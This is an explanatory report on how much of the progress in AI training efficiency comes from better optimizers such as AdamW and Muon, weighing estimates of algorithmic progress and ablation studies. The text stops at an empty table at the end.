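# How much of AI training efficiency progress comes from better optimizers

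## What an optimizer does and how an efficiency gain is measured

An optimizer is the rule that uses gradients to update a neural network's weights at each step of training. A better optimizer can train a large language model to the same quality with less computation. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most developers of these models used the same optimizer, AdamW, for nearly a decade. Muon, which appeared in 2024, has since replaced it in a growing number of large training runs. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that Muon needs only about half as much compute as AdamW.

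Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Forecasters combine this progress with the growth of computing budgets to project future AI systems, and some laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. A single component that halves the compute needed would therefore matter to both forecasts and regulation. Its share of algorithmic progress depends on what researchers count as a gain and on the total they compare it with.

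### One step of training

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2.3 to about 10%. Validation loss is the same average over text that the developers kept out of training.

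For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone rose slightly. If the rate is 0.5, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. In one training step, the computer runs a batch of tokens through the model, calculates the loss and the gradient, and applies the optimizer's rule to change the weights. The simplest rule, which Bowdoin College's *The muon optimizer* gives as its starting point, multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that the developer sets and subtracts the result from the weights.

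Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. A standard approximation for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, is six FLOP per weight per training token, roughly two for the predictions and four for the gradient. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

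### The update rules of SGD, AdamW and Muon

In the formulas below, *w* stands for the weights, *g* for the gradient, *t* for the number of the step and η for the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum is the oldest of the three methods:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, m_t, \qquad m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + g_t$$

The momentum *m* is a decaying sum of past gradients. With β at 0.9, a gradient that stays the same for many steps builds up to ten times its size, while gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel. Every weight has the same learning rate, so a weight with gradients a thousand times larger than another's moves a thousand times further.

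AdamW removes that difference in scale. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced it as a correction to an earlier optimizer, Adam. In the notation of *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) the rule is:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\, w_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here *m̂* is a running average of the gradient and *v̂* a running average of its square, both corrected for starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another a steady gradient of 0.001, the fraction is about 1 for both, and both weights move by about η. A weight whose gradient keeps flipping sign has an average gradient near zero and barely moves. The factor (1 − ηλ) is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The usual implementations of Adam added this pull to the gradient,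 so it was also divided, which weakened it for weights with large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter took it out of the fraction.

Muon treats the weights between two layers as a matrix, a table of rows and columns, and changes the table as a whole:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, \mathrm{NewtonSchulz}(M_t), \qquad M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t$$

The momentum *M* is the same as in SGD, but in matrix form. A matrix stretches space by different amounts along perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The Newton–Schulz iteration is a short series of matrix multiplications that pushes all the singular values towards 1 without changing the directions. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 all end up at roughly 1. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) reports that the usual settings bring them to between 0.7 and 1.3. The update then has about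 the same strength in every direction, which is what "approximately orthogonal" means.

A "Muon" run uses two optimizers. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) explains that Muon updates the matrices inside the network and AdamW updates the rest, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers. Muon's formula also has variants. Essential AI adds weight decay and, following Moonshot AI, multiplies the update by a constant that makes it about the size of an AdamW update. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used training library, lists that scaling and the original one as options. Two results for Muon may therefore come from slightly different rules.

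### Steps, tokens, FLOP and hours

When researchers report that one optimizer is faster than another, they may mean that it needs fewer steps, tokens or FLOP, or less wall-clock time. In every case they fix a target, usually a validation loss, and measure how much each optimizer needs to reach it.

The number of tokens is the number of steps times the batch size. The FLOP count is the number of tokens times the FLOPs per token, plus the FLOPs the optimizer itself uses. The time is the FLOP count divided by the rate at which the hardware performs them. A change in batch size, FLOPs per token, optimizer overhead or hardware speed can therefore make the size of an efficiency gain differ across the four measures.

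Suppose a new optimizer reaches the target in 40% fewer steps than the old one, but each step takes 20% longer. The model has 1 billion weights, each batch holds 1 million tokens, and a step with the old optimizer takes one second. The new optimizer does only 1% more arithmetic per step, and the rest of the extra time is spent moving data between chips.

| Measure | Old optimizer | New optimizer | Gain |
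|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100,000 | 60,000 | 1.67× |
| Tokens | 100 billion | 60 billion | 1.67× |
| FLOP | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.65× |
| Wall-clock time | 27.8 hours | 20 hours | 1.39× |

The same optimizer thus scores anywhere from 1.39× to 1.67×. If the extra 20% were all arithmetic at the usual speed, the gain in FLOP would fall to 1.39× too. The same result can also be quoted in different ways, which adds some confusion: "40% fewer steps" and "1.67 times as efficient" are equivalent. In *Muon optimizer*, the method's public code repository, Jordan claims more than 30% extra sample efficiency for under 3% extra time. If the figures were exactly 30% and 3%, training would use 23% fewer tokens and run 1.26 times as fast.

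Batch size is the number of tokens processed in each training step. Doubling it can often halve the number of steps, which leaves the total number of tokens unchanged. Past a certain size, doubling the batch no longer halves the steps, so the run needs more tokens in total. Essential AI measured this trade-off by training 500-million-weight models at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. It defines Muon's data advantage as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss at a given batch size, divided by the number Muon needs. Each ratio applies to one loss and one batch size, so a figure quoted without them is hard to compare with any other.

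In theory, Muon's savings in tokens and in FLOP are nearly equal. The compute used by the Newton–Schulz iteration depends on the size of the matrices and not on the number of tokens in the batch, so its share of the total shrinks as batches grow. For a run on the scale of Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on batches of 16 million tokens, the theoretical overhead is 0.5%. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a different optimizer, objects that this figure assumes no two chips repeat the same work, and that Moonshot AI's distributed version of Muon could not avoid such repetition. A saving in tokens equals a saving in compute only if compute per token stays the same, which is worth checking for a very large run.

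Time is the least portable of the four, because it depends on the software and the machine. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) gives an example from the further training of finished models. On an image model, where both optimizers ran on a single chip, Muon took 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as Adam. On a language model with 7 billion weights, Muon appeared to take 2.3 to 2.9 times as long, but Adam needed more memory there and its work had to be split across chips differently, so the comparison changed both the optimizer and the way the work was split.

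There is still a good case for timing, because practitioners pay for hours of hardware and a step count favors methods that do a lot of work in each step. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) introduced the AlgoPerf benchmark, which measures the time a method needs to reach a fixed validation target on fixed hardware. For the latest round, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) scored the same 13 entries by both time and steps. The version of Muon in JAX, Google's software library, did slightly better on steps than on time, and a better-optimized PyTorch version did better on time. The step scores probably understate how well slow but step-efficient methods perform, because an entry that ran out of time counted as a failure on both measures, as Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge.

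Algorithmic progress is measured in FLOP, the unit of training compute, so the measure misses some useful inventions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions Flash Attention, a faster way to run one of the transformer's main calculations, which cuts time and energy but leaves the number of FLOP unchanged.

### The compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared different kinds of improvement, such as better prompts and access to tools, by estimating how much additional training compute would have produced the same improvement. They called this the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues apply the idea to training methods and define the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. The compute-equivalent gain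 is the function *f* for which the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the performance of the old method with compute *C*. For example, if *f*(10²²) = 2, the new method reaches with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP the performance that the old method reaches with 10²² FLOP.

The function may be constant, in which case the gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP is also the gain at 10²⁶, and an experiment on a small model is enough to measure the gain for large ones. It may also vary with *C*, so that the gain depends on scale. For example, Gundlach and colleagues compare the transformer with the LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before it. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest loss target and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one.

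The reason lies in how loss falls with compute. For each kind of model they fitted a curve of the form

$$L - L_{\min} = A\, C^{-\alpha}$$

where *L*min is the part of the loss that no model can remove. If the two methods have the same exponent α, their curves run parallel on logarithmic axes and *f* is constant. If the new method has a larger exponent α′, setting the two losses equal and solving for *f* gives a gain that grows in proportion to *C* raised to the power 1 − α/α′. With the fitted values, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, that power is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. A test at small scale would miss most of it. Whether an optimizer's gain behaves in this way is an empirical question, and much of the weight of a claim like "Muon halves compute" rests on it.

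If the old method levels off at a loss above the target, no amount of compute will bring it there, so the gain *f* is undefined at that target.

The definition also covers the settings used with an optimizer's formula, such as the learning rate and the schedule for changing it. Dahl and colleagues argue that an experiment can only compare methods with particular settings. If the old optimizer has a badly chosen learning rate, the measured *f* will partly reflect that mistake. Avoiding this requires a tuned baseline, which means that the researchers searched for the old optimizer's settings as carefully as for the new one's.

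### Log shares

Gains multiply. A method that halves compute, followed by another that halves it again, leaves a quarter of the original amount. To say what part of a total gain belongs to one component, researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

$$\text{log share} = \frac{\ln(\text{component gain})}{\ln(\text{total gain})}$$

Suppose that four inventions each halve the compute needed to reach some loss, from 1,600 units to 800, then 400, 200 and 100. The total gain is 16×. A count of units saved would credit the earliest invention with 800 of the 1,500 units, or 53%, and the latest with 100 units, or 7%, though each did exactly the same thing. Reverse the order and the credit reverses. On logarithms each has ln 2 / ln 16, which is a quarter, in any order, and the four shares add up to one. (The sum works only if the gains really do multiply; improvements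 that overlap yield less together than their product suggests.)

Gundlach and colleagues use the same measure. They reconstruct a total gain of about 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, the product of 352× from the move to transformers, 3.7× from a better balance between model size and amount of training text, and 2.6× from everything else they count. The log shares are 72%, 16% and 12%. Simple division would give the transformer 352/3,360, or about 10%, badly understating the largest cause.

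An optimizer's log share of progress depends on the total it is compared with. The same 2× gain is half of a 4× total, a quarter of a 16× total, and 7% of the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 for all algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023. The share also depends on the period chosen. If the compute needed to reach a given loss falls threefold every year, and one year's fall includes a 2× gain from a new optimizer, the optimizer accounts for 63% of progress in that year and 21% over a three-year span that includes it. An optimizer has no share of progress in a period that ends before it appears. Muon dates from 2024, so its share of the 22,000× is zero, however much compute it saves.

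## Historical estimates of algorithmic progress and why they cannot isolate optimizers

Most estimates of total algorithmic progress come from comparing the compute use and performance of published models from different years. Researchers use these comparisons to calculate how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. Models released years apart usually differ in architecture, training text, hyperparameters and optimizer, so the comparison gives only the combined effect of everything that changed.

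Hernandez and Brown made the best-known early estimate, for image recognition, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, or by half about every 16 months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, later re-examined the method. Its paper *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the estimate depends heavily on the performance target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes algorithms look unimportant, but they might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms look responsible for almost all the progress. The choice of target can change the estimated pace by about a factor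 of ten.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) avoided choosing a target by fitting a single formula to a large set of language models, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for vision in 2022. As *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out, this approach in effect averages over many targets to give a single growth rate. However, it needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

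### Where the 22,000× comes from

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. They could use only the 231 models for which they had the loss on a standard test, the number of weights, the number of tokens in the training text and the publication date. The tests were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The models date from 2012 to 2023. The researchers kept at most three models from each paper so that a few papers would not dominate the result.

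They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law. It relates the loss *L* to the number of weights *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the loss that comes from the model being too small, and the third is the loss that comes from having too little training text. (The preferred version of the fit leaves out *E*, which the data could not pin down.) Ho and colleagues then assumed that algorithmic progress makes each weight and each token count for more every year, at a steady exponential rate:

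$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here *Y* is the publication date, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates of progress. Substituting these "effective" quantities into the scaling law makes the predicted loss depend on a model's size, amount of training text and publication date. A regression then finds the constants that best fit the real models' losses.

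In the preprint of the paper, the exponent β is 0.040, and the logarithm of the third term falls by 0.036 each year. Dividing the second number by the first gives the rate *b*, 0.9 a year, so one token is equivalent to about 2.5 tokens from the year before. The same calculation for weights, 0.004 divided by 0.068, gives only 0.06 a year. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so the two rates add up to 0.96 a year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves roughly every nine months.

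The figures reported by Ho and colleagues changed between the preprint and the published version. The preferred model gave a median halving time of 8.4 months in the preprint (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3) and 6.1 months in the published version (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3). Pooling every variant of the formula they tried gave 7.5 months (interval 1.7 to 22.5), which is the source of the widely quoted "about eight months". A halving every 7.5 months is about a threefold gain each year.

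The 22,000× figure extrapolates that rate over the nine years from 2014, the date of the earliest model whose training compute the researchers knew, to 2023. Nine years contain 14.4 doubling periods of 7.5 months, and 2 to the power 14.4 is about 22,000. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. No comparison in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×, and they warn that some innovations help only at large scale while others stop helping there.

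### The optimizer inside the time trend

The formula has no term for the optimizer. Ho and colleagues list optimization algorithms among the improvements that interest them, but the formula uses a model's publication date as a proxy for all of those improvements. If two teams publish models of the same size in the same month, trained on the same amount of text, the formula predicts the same loss for both, even if one team used a new optimizer and the other an old one. It treats any difference between their actual losses as noise.

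The choice of data makes the problem a little worse. The dataset leaves out minor algorithm changes and ablations (runs that remove or replace one component) that do not alter the number of weights. Swapping the optimizer does not change the number of weights, so this rule would tend to remove the runs that show what an optimizer does. The rule makes sense because the purpose was to follow the field over many years without giving extra weight to a few papers with long lists of variants.

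They separated the effect of one innovation, the transformer, by adding a term that lowers the loss for transformers only. They estimated that the transformer was worth 9.6× in compute (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×), or about 23% of the total on a log scale. This was possible because the dataset contains 103 transformers and 127 models of other types. A similar term for the optimizer would need a similar mix of optimizers, and would probably fail because transformers and Adam-type optimizers became standard at around the same time. Even the transformer estimate is fragile, since it is far below the 352× that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their experiments.

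The regression also struggles to separate progress that makes better use of weights from progress that makes better use of text, which is a much coarser split than isolating optimizers would require. Neither of the preprint's two time coefficients is statistically significant. When one estimate is high, the other is low, and only their sum is reasonably stable. Data that cannot separate two quantities in the formula are unlikely to isolate the effect of optimizers, which the formula leaves out.

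Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend experiments to measure individual innovations. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes one such set of experiments, in which most of the innovations tested had a combined gain of less than 10×.

### Selection bias in the trend

The total itself may be wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date. In practice some have better algorithms than others, and they can find this out in small experiments before they decide how much data and compute to use. Whitfill simplifies the problem by considering only the training text and writes the true relationship as

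$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0) - \beta\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is a developer's hidden advantage. The regression omits the last term, and the estimated rate of progress is β_year divided by β. If developers with better algorithms economize on text, some of the lowest losses will come from models trained on modest amounts of it. Text will then look less useful than it really is, the estimate of β will be too low, and the rate of progress will be too high. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most text, the error runs the other way.

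Whitfill does not claim to know which of these happens. Firms with strong data pipelines may also have strong algorithms, but a firm that is already ahead may see no need to pay for more data. His one piece of evidence on the size of the error is that experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. If selection bias caused the whole gap, the estimated rate of progress would be about nine times the true rate. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and thought it might come from the range of model sizes in their data.

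Whitfill also ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates but made-up losses, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression returned 16.5% when the correlation between hidden advantage and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which nobody has measured, and he warns against taking them too seriously.

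In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He also reports the original estimate recalculated on updated data, which is threefold a year with a wider 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×.

### Faster estimates from newer models

The WikiText data end in 2023. Two later estimates, which measure capability by scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks), find faster progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI combined scores from many benchmarks into a single scale and modelled how position on it depends on training compute and time. With their main method, they estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold per year, with intervals that run from 2× to 50× across families of models.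 A different statistical method gives 20×. As a check, they looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The median reduction was about 10× a year, in a range from 2× to 400×, but they call this method quite unreliable.

The largest of the recent figures is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. For each level on a widely used index of model quality, the analysis fits a line over time through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any model before them. The slope is the rate of progress at that level. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope is 16× a year and a weighted average is about 60×. The final estimate, which also accounts for other evidence, is about 20× a year, with an 80% interval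 from 2× to 200×.

These lines often rest on a handful of models, and a single inefficient model at the start can make a line very steep, because the next efficient model then looks like a breakthrough. One critic argued that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for weaker algorithms with very large amounts of compute. The line that starts with Grok 3 has a slope of about 30,000× a year, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with what is estimated to be a fraction of the compute. When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim that those two models drove the result. The median is therefore much more secure than the average. Ho gives a similar warning from his own data. GPT-5 came out a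 month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extended to a full year, that one pair implies a gain of about 240 million×.

MIRI's figure also measures a different kind of progress, which is how little compute a second developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because the second developer can train on the first model's outputs (distillation), and the compute spent on the first model does not count towards the second. A better optimizer would also speed up catching up, and Muon appeared during the period covered, so the total may include some of its effect, mixed with the effects of distillation, reasoning training and better data.

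### The dispute over data and algorithms

In his 2026 essay, Ho doubts that changes to algorithms can explain such rates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At 10× a year, his best guess for the current pace, it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models are built in fairly similar ways. He suggests that most of the gain comes from better training data, and thinks that a few older innovations, such as the transformer, have become more valuable as models have grown. His claim about data relies on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which argues that developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often AI-generated text. But Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to matter more, including the growing use of Muon in place of AdamW.

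Ho's most concrete example of how much data can matter is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the compute, a 30- to 40-fold gain in compute efficiency. But he is not sure that data explains all algorithmic progress, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast improvement.

Patel and Han directly compared the contributions of data and training recipes in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They chose one publicly documented training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on every combination. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text collections from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses trained classifiers to select text. They scored each model on ten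 fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text was worth 12.0× in compute and the newest recipe 3.7×.

The 3.7× combines the optimizer with the learning-rate schedule, the way the model encodes word order, the starting values of the weights and several other changes, and Patel and Han did not vary the optimizer alone. Multiplying separate gains is also risky. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is 44, but changing the text and the recipe together gave 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. Some of the gains must overlap when measured in compute, although Patel and Han found that the effects on benchmark scores are mostly additive.

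The models in this experiment were also tiny by current standards. Patel and Han point out that small models may benefit unusually strongly from clean text, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text, and that much of the work on recipes has gone into making very large training runs possible. They tuned little besides the learning rate, so they expect the uncertainty in the recipe figures to be larger than their error bars show. The 3.7× figure is therefore a weak guide to how much recipes, and the optimizers in them, contribute to frontier models.

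In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes puts architectures, tokenizers and optimizers in one category and guesses that, apart from the transformer itself, it has produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes about 3× to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, less than 1.5× to five smaller changes, and about 2× to everything else, including Muon and several other tricks. A reader replied that Muon alone gives about a 2× gain, as much as the earlier move from SGD to AdamW, but gave no measurement. If the reader is right, Muon would account for the full 2× that Byrnes assigns to that group. Byrnes says that he has no experience training language models and wrote the essay quickly, so his categories are more useful than his numbers.

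He illustrates them with nanochat, an open-source project that matches GPT-2's benchmark performance for $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He roughly breaks down that 600× fall in cost into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the hardware and 8× from better data. Excluding the gain from cheaper hardware, data accounts for 45% of the improvement on a log scale, and learning algorithms, including optimizers, account for 35%.

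Byrnes and Ho disagree about data less than it first appears. Byrnes accepts that better data raises benchmark scores a great deal, but argues that cleaner training data does little to reduce loss on fixed pieces of text, which is what Ho and colleagues measured. On this view, better data is a good explanation for the sixfold to sixtyfold rates from benchmarks, but a much weaker one for the 22,000×. Byrnes prefers the explanation that scale-dependent gains inflate the 22,000× trend. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute, so a regression with a fixed yearly rate can show apparent progress even in years without new inventions.

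Another reader replied that the dataset contains models of many sizes from the same years, so the regression should in principle be able to separate the effects of scale and time. This is hard in practice because larger models tend to be newer. Ho now accepts that scale-dependence probably explains part of the measured trend.

### An optimizer's share of the total

The log share of a 2× gain in the 22,000× is about 7%, and that of a 1.67× gain is about 5%. A 2× gain is worth exactly one halving of the compute needed. Its log share of nine years of progress is therefore the halving time divided by 108 months, which makes it easy to see how much the answer depends on the uncertain trend:

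| Halving time | Source | Total over nine years | Share of a 1.67× gain | Share of a 2× gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | Fast end of Ho and colleagues' pooled interval | about 10¹⁹× | 1% | 2% |
| 6.1 months | Their preferred model | 210,000× | 4% | 6% |
| 7.5 months | Their pooled median | 22,000× | 5% | 7% |
| 22.5 months | Slow end of the pooled interval | 28× | 15% | 21% |
| 67.5 months | Pooled median, slowed ninefold as in Whitfill's first-pass argument | 3× | 46% | 62% |

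The first row is not believable, and Ho and colleagues are also skeptical of such fast rates. The last row uses Whitfill's rough figure as is. Across the other three rows, the share that a 2× gain represents still ranges from 6% to 21%, even though the optimizer does not change.

None of these percentages measures what optimizers contributed. The 1.67× and 2× are assumed gains of the size claimed for Muon, which was introduced after the data end. The 22,000× includes the optimizer improvements made between 2014 and 2023, such as the spread of Adam and AdamW, but the regression cannot separate them from the other improvements. An optimizer's gain usually comes from runs at one scale with everything else held fixed, while the total comes from a trend across different scales, architectures and texts. Dividing one by the other assumes that the optimizer would have given the same gain in all of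 those settings, with no overlap with the other improvements. To measure an optimizer's share, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it, and do the same for the other changes that make up the total.

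## Ablation experiments that isolate the optimizer

Gundlach and colleagues trained a small Transformer repeatedly, changing one component at a time to separate the optimizer's effect from those of the other components. Their model has 3.6 million weights, about 1/100,000 as many as Llama 3 405B. They trained it on 72 million tokens, or 20 per weight, from C4, a public collection of web text. This took roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

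For each version of the model, they tried at least three learning rates and measured the compute needed to bring the validation loss down to 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach. This is an easy target, because a model at that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of only about 0.5%. Guessing uniformly at random among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8.

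The optimizer test compared AdamW to SGD with momentum. SGD often fails on Transformers, so Gundlach and colleagues used settings that had worked in *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025): a batch of 64 text sequences, a momentum of 0.98 and no weight decay.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
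| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Choice among three common learning-rate schedules | under 5% |
| AdamW instead of Adam | negligible |

Normalization rescales the numbers that pass from layer to layer, position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens, and the activation function lets a layer do more than add and multiply. The optimizer, AdamW, produced a larger gain than anything else on the list except the placement of the normalization. If all these gains multiplied, AdamW would account for just under 30% of the total gain on a log scale.

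### The scaling test

To see whether the gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and fitted a line to the best loss at each amount of compute, as they did when comparing Transformers with LSTMs. They set the learning rates by trying eight values at each of 11 model sizes, with 5% of the full token budget per trial.

Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the exercise with SGD and found that its line ran almost parallel to AdamW's, which suggests a roughly constant gain. They cite earlier studies by Hestness and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues that also reported little change in scaling exponents across architectures or optimizers.

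This evidence is fairly weak. The SGD runs were noticeably less stable, and their curve bends slightly at the start. The paper's table of fitted exponents omits SGD. A difference between exponents that is too small to see on a plot could still matter at large scale. If SGD's exponent were 0.090 and AdamW's 0.093, a gain of 1.67× at 10¹⁵ FLOP would grow to about 2.8× at 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues conclude only that optimizers may give a constant gain.

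Even a 2.8× gain would be small next to the gains they found to depend strongly on scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to about 77× at 2017 compute budgets and an extrapolated 352× at 2023 budgets, which they estimate at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The other scale-dependent gain comes from dividing compute differently between weights and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more weights. Under the Chinchilla law, weights and text should grow equally. The two recipes perform almost the same at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but Chinchilla does better at larger ones. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from switching to Chinchilla is about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

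### Why the separate gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro Transformer", which resembles the original 2017 design, by reverting four components of their modern Transformer at once: the activation function, the normalization, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains of these components multiplied, the modern model would be 3.55× as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. Over the whole chain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, compared with a measured gain of 7.9×.

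They explain the shortfall by comparing the model to a car. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts weren't designed for it. Similarly, removing one component from a finished Transformer measures the component's own value plus the damage from the mismatch. Each ablation includes some of that damage, so the product of the ablations overstates the total.

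The size of the overlap is uncertain. The 1.33× comes from lines fitted across many model sizes, while the gains in the table come from one model size. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead of fitted lines, the modern Transformer's gain over the Retro version was 2.7×. On a log scale, the four changes together therefore produced either 22% or 78% of the sum of their separate gains. The 78% is probably the fairer figure because it uses the same kind of measurement for the combined and separate gains.

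Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found much less overlap. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million weights for 50,000 steps each. They added one component at a time to a plain baseline and counted the steps each version needed to match the baseline's final loss.

| Addition | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
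| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Flash Attention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | 1.92× |
| All three together, as measured | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The combined gains come within about 6% of the products. One possible reason for the difference is that Sanderson and colleagues added components to a simple model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a finished one. Sanderson and colleagues also combined fewer changes. Another difficulty is that layer normalization and rotary encoding, which Sanderson and colleagues classify as independent of compute, both gave smaller gains in the larger model.

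Neither team varied the optimizer together with the other components, so these experiments don't show how much of AdamW's 1.67× gain would remain when they are combined. If the gain overlapped with the rest as much as the four reverted components overlapped with one another, it would shrink to between 1.12× and 1.49×.

### The optimizer's place in the totals

The totals that Gundlach and colleagues report probably include no optimizer change, which would make them unsuitable for estimating an optimizer's share. The researchers trained the modern Transformer, the Retro Transformer and the LSTM with AdamW, although they turned off its momentum for the LSTM. The 7.9× therefore compares two models trained with the same optimizer.

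The same seems to be true of the 3,360× that they reconstruct for 2012 to 2023. The largest factor, 352×, is the gain of one AdamW-trained model over another. The 3.7× comes from a calculation about the balance of weights and text. The remaining 2.6× is almost exactly the product of the 1.33× from the Retro comparison and the 2× that they take from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, so the total does not seem to include the 1.67×.

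The optimizer's share of these totals is zero because of how the study was designed. To estimate a share, the table below adds the optimizer back by multiplying each total by 1.67 and taking the log share of that factor.

| Comparison | Total without the optimizer | Log share of a 1.67× optimizer gain |
|---|---|---|
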